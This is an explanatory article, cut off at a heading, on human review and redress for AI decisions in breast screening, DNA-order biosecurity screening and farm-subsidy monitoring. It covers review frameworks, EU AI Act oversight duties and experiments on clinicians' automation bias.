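# Human review and the right to challenge AI decisions in healthcare, biotechnology and environmental work

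## What the safeguard is and why people rely on it

Human review and redress are two safeguards that governments, hospitals and companies attach to AI systems whose outputs can hurt people. Human review means that a person checks what the AI produced. Redress means any formal way for an affected person or community to get a decision corrected or a harm remedied. Supporters say that together these safeguards keep someone accountable and ensure that people are treated equitably. Healthcare, biotechnology and environmental work are demanding tests of that claim because a wrong decision can injure a patient, release a dangerous product or cost a family its income.

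### Three decisions

In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 12 sites that added AI to this routine between July 2021 and February 2023. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged a set of images clear but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. If either radiologist found the images suspicious, the case went to a conference of both radiologists and a head radiologist, who decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

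A woman being screened has few ways to object. EDITH's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) lists them for a British trial of AI in breast screening that plans to include 660,000 women. She can refuse AI before or during her appointment. If she refuses later, the AI may already have read her images, and nobody can undo that. She can complain to the research team, to a senior official independent of the study, or to the hospital's patient advice service. The NHS leaflet *Breast screening information for women diagnosed with breast cancer between screening appointments* explains that if cancer appears between two screenings, staff routinely review her earlier results. Under the guidance in *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, she can ask what they found.

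In the biotechnology case, a laboratory orders synthetic DNA from a commercial manufacturer, whose screening software flags the sequence because it resembles a gene from a dangerous pathogen or one that encodes a toxin. The company's biosecurity specialist looks at the match, checks who the customer is and may ask what the DNA is for. The company then ships the order or refuses it. A customer who thinks the flag is wrong can send evidence of a legitimate experiment, but the people a dangerous product would injure have no part in the process.

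For example, a farmer may claim a subsidy for keeping a meadow and mowing it once a year. The paying agency runs satellite images through a classifier, which finds no sign of mowing. An official may look at the images, ask for a photograph or send an inspector before the agency cuts the payment. The farmer can answer with dated photographs taken in the field, and can appeal if the agency makes the cut anyway.

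### The terms

All three decisions have a reviewer, the person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect, but they differ in how much depends on that person. A human in the loop must act on each case before the output takes effect. The German radiologists are in the loop because the programme does nothing with the images until they have reported on them. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can step in. People over the loop decide whether the system should run, for what purpose and with what settings; policy documents often call this "human in command".

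Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match these arrangements to risk and take several of their examples from clinical trials. When AI picks candidates for a trial, they want a researcher in the loop to confirm the picks. When AI processes reports of non-serious side effects, they would let it run and pass difficult reports to a person on the loop. Their example of human in command, in which a researcher approves, changes or rejects the AI's safety predictions, is less helpful because it is hard to tell apart from being in the loop.

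*From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a review of governance in healthcare and software, also uses "human in the loop" loosely, applying it to people who take part at several points between a system's design and its monitoring. By that definition, a hospital could have many humans in the loop without anyone looking at an individual patient's result, which is the review that matters to the patient.

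One system can also mix the arrangements. The DNA company's specialist is in the loop for orders that the software flags, but at best on the loop for orders that it passes. The same goes for the farm agency if it pays without a second look whenever the satellite reading agrees with the farmer's declaration. The claim that "a human reviews the AI's decisions" may therefore be true only of flagged cases.

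Contestability means that people affected by a decision system can dispute its outputs effectively. An agency with an appeals office can still run a system that nobody can contest if people never learn that AI played a part, get no reasons, or reach an official who has no power to change the result. Legal guarantees against these failures vary from place to place.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. A radiologist shows the first form by calling a woman back because of an alert that the images do not support, and the second by missing a visible tumour because the software tagged the scan as normal. Experiments have produced both forms in trained professionals, and the whole safeguard is vulnerable to them.

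### The argument

Kandikatla and Radeljić put the common view in one line when they write that human oversight "safeguards ethical use, upholds human rights, and maintains accountability". The reasoning behind such statements usually stays implicit. Laid out with redress included, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI makes errors that people can recognise.
2. A reviewer will recognise these errors and correct them.
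3. A named person can be held to answer for the decision.
4. Affected people can find and dispute the errors that remain.
5. Corrections reach everyone, including the people whom the system serves worst.
6. Therefore human review and redress preserve accountability and equity.

The safeguard is appealing because people only have to judge the model's output, not understand how the model works. Doctors, inspectors and appeals officers already exist, and so do the rules for holding them responsible. According to *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop*, the ethics frameworks of 2016 to 2020 treated oversight as an ideal and assumed that AI could be added to existing work without changing the conditions under which people decide. The EU's AI Act later made oversight a binding design requirement for high-risk systems, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls for both oversight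 and redress in its AI principles. However, the first five premises are all factual claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

People can recognise AI errors at least some of the time. In the German study, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal in the group with AI support. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of them to a conference, called back 1,905 women and found 20 cancers that the software had missed. They confirmed no cancer in the other 1,885 women they recalled. The software also helped radiologists correct their own errors. They accepted its alerts on scans they had first called clear, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

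In environmental work, an official who doubts a satellite reading can inspect the field, but a biotechnology specialist who doubts a verdict on an unfamiliar DNA sequence may have to check it with another piece of software, because the specialist can't tell by looking at the sequence what it would do.

A reviewer who can correct an error may not do so. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of the 2,233 alerts the software showed them. The radiologists were clearly not approving alerts automatically, although rejecting an alert helps only if the rejection is correct. The reading times are less reassuring, with a median of 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag. Some of the gap may be sensible, since the tagged scans should be easier to read, but it also means that a cancer the software had wrongly tagged as normal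 got about half the reading time.

Supporters argue that human review provides accountability because a named person is responsible for the decision. EDITH promises that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. In one arm of the trial, however, a single expert checks the images if the AI has rated cancer unlikely, so the promise can hardly cover every all-clear. Kandikatla and Radeljić themselves also report the objection that putting a person into the process may create a "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients are wrongly blamed for the failures of an opaque system.

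People can dispute an AI decision only if they know AI was involved and can tell that the decision may be wrong. Women in the EDITH trial do not learn which group they are in, so a woman with a clear result cannot tell whether AI contributed to it. This is ordinary practice in a randomised trial, and the trial team has good reasons for it, but it leaves her with nothing specific to challenge. Even with full disclosure, she could not tell a wrong all-clear from a correct one until symptoms appeared.

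The premise that the safeguard protects everyone matters most for equity and is the easiest to overlook. A successful appeal corrects one case. If the classifier misreads steep meadows, the farmer who appeals gets the money back, but the neighbour with the same slope and no time for paperwork does not. Somebody has to use the appeal to correct the system itself. Some failures can't be seen in single cases. The EDITH team will compare how well each AI system works for different groups of women, which no woman could discover by complaining about her own scan.

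### Why two layers

Review and redress are attractive together because each covers a gap in the other. Review comes before the harm and, where the human really is in the loop, covers every case, including those of people who would never complain. But the reviewer knows only what is in the file. Redress comes afterwards and covers only people who ask for it, though they bring information that nobody else has. For example, the farmer knows that the mowing took place in the week when cloud hid the field, and the scientist knows what the experiment is for.

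Suppose an AI system makes E wrong decisions. Reviewers catch a share c of them, a share a of the people still wronged appeal, and a share r of those appeals succeed. The number of errors that remain is E × (1 − c) × (1 − a × r). The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula and start from 500 errors.

| Errors that reviewers catch | Wronged people who appeal | Appeals that succeed | Errors left of 500 |
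|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 80% | 30 |
| 70% | 10% | 80% | 138 |
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 368 |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 392 |

The top row shows the safeguard as its supporters picture it. In the third row, reviewers mostly defer to the machine and few people appeal, so nearly three quarters of the errors survive even though four in five appeals succeed. Anyone who looked only at the success rate of appeals would think the system was working well.

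The bottom row shows what can happen when the person who hears the appeal sees the same AI output as the first reviewer. If two checks each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors get through both. If the second check misses exactly what the first missed, it adds nothing and 30% still get through. An appeal officer who sees the same risk score or satellite classification, along with a colleague's agreement, is likely to miss the same errors. The second check is most useful when it starts from different evidence, such as the raw images or the farmer's photographs. The German sites used a version of this idea within the review itself, since the radiologist had to give a reading before any alert appeared.

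Redress has another limit that no appeal procedure can fix. It depends on someone who has been harmed, knows it, and has a reason to complain. A farmer who loses a payment will complain, and so will a scientist whose order the company refuses. But if the software wrongly approves a dangerous sequence or an illegally cleared field, the customer or landowner has no reason to complain, and the people at risk don't know about the error.

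Breast screening shows how late a correction can come. About 6,000 women a year in England develop cancer between screenings, and about 1,200 of them had a cancer that their previous screen did not pick up, according to the government's *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme*. These figures cover the whole programme and do not measure AI error. Usually the signs were hard to see except in hindsight. In a small number of cases, other screeners think the readers should have seen them, and the service must then investigate and offer a formal apology. The apology provides some redress, but it comes after months without treatment.

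### What the public asks for

The safeguard is popular. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) polled 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28. They published the results on October 29 in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. The margin of error was plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, according to the news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). Heath (2026) covered the survey in November in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, a slightly misleading title because the respondents came from the general population.

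For each of eight healthcare tasks, respondents chose between AI alone, AI with final human review, and no AI. For translation, 52% were open to AI with human review and 26% to AI alone, while 12% wanted no AI. Roughly half or more accepted AI with human review for analysing and explaining scans and lab tests. Resistance was strongest for insurance claims, where 46% wanted no AI involved in the decision and only 5% would let it decide alone. When asked about AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable and 30% were comfortable.

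These answers are good evidence that people want a human to check, but they don't show whether the checking works. Pew asked about attitudes, and respondents can't know how often a radiologist or an insurer's doctor catches a mistake. People also want more say than they feel they have. In Pew findings from August, 72% called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about the use of AI (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Yet 53% felt that they had little or no control over its use in their care (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*).

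Expectations differed by income, which bears on the claim about equity. Of adults with higher incomes, 55% expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of those with lower incomes. Trust also depends on who the reviewer works for. At least half of respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies, AI companies and government handle AI in healthcare, while only a quarter felt that way about doctors. These groups can overlap, since an insurer's reviewer may well be a doctor paid by the insurer.

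## What a human reviewer is asked to do

Pew offered its respondents the option of AI with final human review, but a reviewer's job can vary widely. One doctor may be able to rewrite an AI's treatment plan, while another can only cancel it or explain it to the patient. Whether review protects anyone depends on what the doctor can change and why the hospital wants a doctor to review the plan.

### What the reviewer can change

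*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts review arrangements by how far the person can affect the result. It borrows the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source and carries on with whatever answer comes back. In the paper, the outside source is a person.

Some questions make no difference to the outcome. Chiodo and colleagues therefore define a real query as a point where the process can branch depending on the person's answer and can still end in more than one output. If a doctor must tick a box but the software produces the same prescription either way, the box is not a real query. An emergency stop doesn't count either, because it ends the process without an output. Counting the real queries gives three arrangements:

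- In trivial monitoring there are none. The person can let the machine finish or stop it.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- In involved interaction there are several, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer can change what the machine does next.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to plan treatment for a woman whose irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. A blood thinner would lower that risk but make bleeding more likely. Under trivial monitoring, the software uses her record to generate a finished prescription, which the doctor can send to the pharmacy or cancel. Under endpoint action, the software offers a few options, such as those with the lowest stroke risk and the lowest bleeding risk, and the doctor picks one. Under involved interaction, the doctor enters the problem, and the software prompts the doctor to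 enter whether the patient has fallen recently and, because she has, which painkillers she takes. It may end by proposing a kidney test before any drug.

The arrangement matters most when the doctor has information that the software lacks. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of software that rates a treatment's risk on the assumption that a blood transfusion will be available. This assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. If the woman with the irregular heartbeat is a Jehovah's Witness, a doctor who is a trivial monitor can only cancel the prescription, which leaves her without a plan. With endpoint action, the doctor can choose the option with the lowest risk of bleeding, but the software has assessed every option on the same false assumption. Only involved interaction lets the doctor correct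 the assumption before the software assesses the options.

These categories don't match the usual distinction between humans in the loop and humans on the loop. A doctor who must approve every prescription is in the loop, but if the doctor can't alter the prescription, the arrangement is still trivial monitoring. A yes-or-no decision can also be a real query. When a German radiologist rejected an alert on a mammogram, the rejection did more than halt the process, because it could mean that nobody called the woman back, which is itself a medical outcome.

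Chiodo and colleagues argue that in high-stakes cases the law should require at least endpoint action, and ideally involved interaction. Part of their argument is a comparison with two kinds of reduction in computer science. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the machine prepares the problem and an outside source finishes it with one answer. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can consult the source as often as it needs, and which can solve more problems with the same source. In practice, a doctor who takes part throughout has more chances to notice a mistake early and to bring in the patient's values.

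Chiodo and colleagues argue about what a person could do, but they don't test whether doctors in involved interaction catch more errors. They accept that involved interaction won't be best everywhere. It also makes it harder to work out afterwards who caused a mistake, and reviewers in a screening programme with hundreds of thousands of scans could hardly have an open-ended exchange about each one.

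They also point out that the mathematics does not account for human limits. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is computationally much the same as a single question at the end, but a doctor could answer the 20 questions in a few minutes and could never choose from a menu of all 1,048,576 combinations of answers.

It is also hard to tell from outside which arrangement a hospital really has. Software can require a doctor to enter information that it could work out itself, or a judgement that has no effect on the result. Doctors can also stop exercising a real choice. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a lender's decision as solely automated under data protection law because the lender relied so heavily on a credit score. The lender's staff could have decided otherwise, but they considered only the score. A doctor who always takes the first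 option on the list is in much the same position.

### How review breaks down

Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways that review can fail into five groups:

- The AI fails, for example because it meets an input that its designers did not expect.
- The workflow fails, because the reviewer has too little power, time or support, or hears about the problem too late.
- The interface fails, because the output is incomplete or confusing, or nobody has trained the reviewer to read it.
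- The reviewer fails, through automation bias, tiredness, stress, conflicting motives or a lack of courage.
- Outside pressures interfere, such as badly designed laws or unrealistic public expectations.

Only one of these groups is about the reviewer's own shortcomings, yet "human error" is often the first explanation after an accident.

People doing trivial monitoring are especially prone to inattention because they have little to do. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the United States. The employee at the wheel had had no task for 19 minutes and was looking down, allegedly at a phone. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. A driver who was watching the road might have braked in time.

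Endpoint action relies entirely on what the reviewer does at one moment. At the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, two men allegedly got guns past a system in which AI scanners flagged visitors and staff then searched them. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that a long run of false alarms may have tired the staff and reduced their trust in the scanner. This is conjecture about one incident, but a biosecurity specialist who checks one harmless DNA order after another could easily grow tired and lose trust in the same way.

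A review that involves more back-and-forth between the doctor and the software can go wrong in more ways. Each may leave the same check to the other, and small biases can build up over many exchanges. A long record of clicks and answers may also look like careful review even if none of the answers changed the result much.

### Why the person is there

Even a reviewer with plenty of power may be the wrong person if nobody has decided what the reviewer should do. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop can play, and one person often has several. The examples below are illustrative.

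| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt the output to the situation or counter bias | A dermatologist overrules a classifier that often misreads dark skin |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | A nurse stops a faulty automated drug pump |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A doctor explains why a patient must wait for surgery |
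| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | A doctor hears the patient's side before refusing treatment |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility for the outcome | A doctor signs the prescription |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | A hospital names an overseer because its policy demands one |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A specialist must release each flagged DNA order |
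| Warm body | Keep a human in work | A professional body insists on a signature to protect jobs |
| Interface | Help others use the system | A doctor turns a patient's account of symptoms into medical terms |

Most people probably think of the corrective role first. Crootof and colleagues illustrate it with software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud. The software accused people and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Among the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. Review probably helped a great deal, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and a 44% error rate is still terrible.

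Each role needs different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A reviewer who gives honest reasons needs insight into how the system reached its output, but doesn't need the power to change it. A person whose only purpose is to take the blame needs neither. A doctor's signature on every AI report in a hospital therefore shows that someone will answer for the reports, but not that anyone corrected them.

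Dignity is harder to define. Some people hold that a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker view more acceptable, that human involvement matters because the person listens, considers the circumstances or gives the patient a chance to object. On this view, a doctor who approves the machine's output without reading it does nothing for the patient's dignity.

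A review process that suits one of the reviewer's roles can interfere with another. For example, a hospital's software might detect signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but page a doctor only after a nurse confirms the alarm. This step works well for correcting false alarms, but it delays the emergency response if the nurse is busy with another patient when a real case comes up.

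Something like this happened during the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, which Chiodo and colleagues use as an example although the alarm involved no AI. To avoid false callouts, French fire alarms do not alert the fire brigade automatically, so a person had to check first. The system sent the word "fire" without an exact location to an employee on his third day on the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then phoned his manager rather than the fire brigade. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade.

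### The MABA-MABA trap

People often justify human review by pointing out that humans and machines are good at different things. The idea goes back at least to 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts wrote that in air traffic control, machines were better at routine work and people were better at improvising. Engineers shortened this to MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

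Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the assumption that a system built from such a list will have the strengths of both. They accept that the lists contain some truth. Software is fast and consistent, even at tedious work, while a doctor can recognise an odd case and bend a rule. But they argue that a hybrid system doesn't simply combine the strengths of its parts, because automation changes the work the person does.

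If software takes over the easy scans, the radiologist has to read the hard ones and watch for rare mistakes in the rest, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events. The radiologist also gets less practice on ordinary scans, which may weaken the skill needed to spot the software's errors. Asking radiologists to supervise the software is also odd if the hospital bought it because it does the job better than they do.

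Handing control back to people can create a new danger, as it did when the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with another ship in August 2017. The captain distrusted the destroyer's error-prone navigation system, so he used it in manual mode. He didn't know that manual mode switched off several safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The destroyer turned unexpectedly, and ten sailors died in the collision.

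Hybrid systems can still work. Crootof and colleagues mention that teams of people and chess programs were, at least for a time, better than either alone, and the German radiologists and their software corrected some of each other's errors. But somebody has to design how the person and the machine work together. American rules for automatic train control cover this in some detail. Designers must allow for an operator's limited memory and attention, give enough warning before the operator has to act, explain what the automation has done and why, and use no more than seven colours on the display. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, requires makers of certain devices to test whether the intended users can use them effectively, but its design guidance is much more general.

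### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. For mammogram software, the provider would typically be a software company and the deployer a hospital or screening service.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the provider's duties. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

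- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

With only a stop button, a reviewer could do no more than trivial monitoring. The power to reverse an output gives the reviewer at least one real choice. Chiodo and colleagues agree that the word "effectively" rules out trivial monitoring, but they complain that the law doesn't specify what should replace it. They also think Article 14 is too demanding in requiring reviewers to help prevent risks to fundamental rights. A reviewer who sees only a probability score can't tell whether it infringes anyone's rights.

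The provision on automation bias only requires providers to help reviewers stay aware of the problem, not to prevent it. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist has to read in a shift.

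The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. These duties partly address a criticism by Crootof and colleagues that the 2021 draft only required users of a system to follow the manual on oversight. But Article 26 doesn't mention time. A hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist with full authority to overrule the software, but allow only a few seconds for each scan. The duty to support reviewers might be read to forbid this, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

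These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment and access to essential services. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, confirms that the 2028 date covers AI embedded in medical devices.

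Even then, medical devices may not be subject to the full set of rules. The amendment removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, but kept medical devices. It also lets the Commission limit some requirements where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection, and requires it to specify these cases by August 2, 2027. The Commission can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so device law could take over part of the software company's duty to make review possible while the hospital's duty to appoint a competent reviewer remains in full.

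The exemption for older systems may matter more. If a model is lawfully on the market before the deadline, the new duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the company can keep selling new units of the same model. An AI mammogram reader first sold in July 2028 could stay in use for years without meeting Article 14 or Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, and this deadline may apply to systems in some public hospitals.

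### What the reviewer needs

Crootof and colleagues think a person can legitimately answer for a final decision if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. A reviewer needs the same things to correct errors, whether or not the law requires them.

Reviewers have enough time if they can form their own opinion before accepting or rejecting the AI's output. Judging by the German reading times, they may spend too little time on a scan that the software has wrongly marked as normal.

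Like an appeal officer, the reviewer also needs some information from sources other than the AI. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an instrument wrongly indicated that an open valve was closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators then took steps that uncovered the core. An insurer's doctor who sees a risk score but not the patient's records has a similar problem.

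A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the AI system. A good cardiologist may not know that a program performs badly on patients with a pacemaker. The 2026 amendment weakened the AI Act's general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still separately requires overseers to be competent and trained.

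Reviewers need to be able to use their authority without being punished by their employer or the law. Many American states require doctors to consult a database before they prescribe opioids and similar drugs. The company behind NarxCare, a risk score used for this purpose, insists that the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. Doctors are free to overrule the score, but they have a strong reason not to because, as Crootof and colleagues explain, a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution.

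Even all four may not be enough. Chiodo and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and others that adds self-control and intentions that fit the purpose of oversight. An insurer's doctor could have the time, records, training and power to approve a treatment and still turn it down because the company rewards denials.

Organisations don't always check for this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart may show who has the authority to overrule the system, but not how long that person has to review each case or whether they have ever overruled it.

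## Why reviewers defer to AI recommendations and what reduces it

A reviewer who has the time, training and authority to reject a wrong output may accept it anyway. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and have since measured it in hundreds of doctors and nurses. The reviewers in these experiments catch some errors, but wrong advice usually makes their judgement worse. Only a few proposed remedies have shown a benefit in a trial.

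### Why deferring is tempting

Busy reviewers have little attention to spare for checking an AI's output. In 2010 the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which summarises their work, people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they already have a lot to think about.

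Some outputs are also harder to check than others. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, points out that a radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, while checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez offers this only as a hypothesis about why AI helps more with some tasks than with others, but it fits the finding, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, that people defer more as an output gets harder to verify. By that reasoning, an official who can look at a photograph of a meadow should defer less than a biosecurity specialist with an unfamiliar DNA sequence. The experiments below don't test this, because their participants all work in healthcare.

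Reviewers also learn that the software is usually right, and each check that ends in agreement makes the next one seem less worthwhile. Deferring can be reasonable. Suppose software answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 85% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 18.5% of cases, made up of 14.25% where the doctor is wrong and 4.25% where the software is wrong. A doctor who always defers when they disagree will be right in 77% of those cases, but will also accept all of the software's errors.

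People's later judgements also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. A doctor who reads that pneumonia is likely before opening the X-ray may look for signs of pneumonia and stop after finding a few. A doctor's own first impression can be an anchor too. Sánchez recounts a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to the chatbot GPT-4 barely changed physicians' diagnostic scores. The researchers proposed, but did not test, that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

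Chatbots may make this worse because they give advice in fluent, confident prose, an idea Sánchez considers plausible but untested. People also defer to human experts. In one experiment Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent.

### Bad advice and missing alerts

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues on the two forms of automation bias: errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) and errors of omission (missing what the software did not flag).

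Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which reviewers miss what the AI failed to flag. Ten readers from the British breast screening service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the AI and only 39% with it. The drop is large, although the researchers deliberately included many AI errors and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

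Errors of omission are harder to guard against. A radiologist can examine the spot marked by a false alert and reject it, but catching something the software missed requires searching the whole image as carefully as if the software were not there. The German radiologists spent less time reading scans tagged as normal, which may partly reflect a less careful search. In DNA screening, a specialist who sees only flagged orders cannot catch an order the software should have flagged but didn't.

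### Measuring reliance

A hospital can easily count how often its doctors agree with the software, but this doesn't reveal whether they were right to agree.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that separate useful reliance from harmful reliance. The person answers first, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept help when they need it:

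RAIR = (cases where the person was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the person's final answer was right) ÷ (all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people resist wrong advice:

RSR = (cases where the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the person's final answer was right) ÷ (all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong)

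*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the same definitions, scoring each case 1 or 0 and dividing one total by the other. The measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start because such cases do not clearly show whether the person relied on the AI (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023).

An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always copies the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Both scores are calculated using the answer the reviewer gave before seeing the AI's output. If a hospital's software shows the AI's verdict as soon as a scan opens, the hospital has no record of that first answer and can't calculate either score from its ordinary work.

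### The experiments of 2023

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez reviews in detail, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first 10 correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

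| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it compares them with right ones, which may have improved accuracy, rather than with no suggestion.

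*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) measured clinicians' accuracy both with and without AI. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

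The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points compared with having no AI. These clinicians had the patient's symptoms, test results and X-ray in front of them but gave this independent evidence too little weight.

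### Doctors and chatbots

The models in those experiments produced a rating or a likelihood, whereas a chatbot can also give reasons for its answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references available. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

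The physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top-choice diagnosis alone, the difference was 18.3 points. Consulting the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

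These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the whole loss came from the three with wrong advice, it was about 28 points on each. As in Dratsch's study of radiologists, the loss is measured against performance with good advice, not performance without AI.

Reviewers who doubt a recommendation may still accept it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 cases, 11 of them with wrong AI recommendations. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones. They still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748), and they rejected 16% of the correct ones.

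*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a similar gap among trainee doctors who assessed breast images. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the trainees often still put the image in the right category. But in 19.4% of those cases, they changed the plan for the patient to match the wrong estimate, which an auditor who checked only the category would have missed.

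### When the chatbot cites its sources

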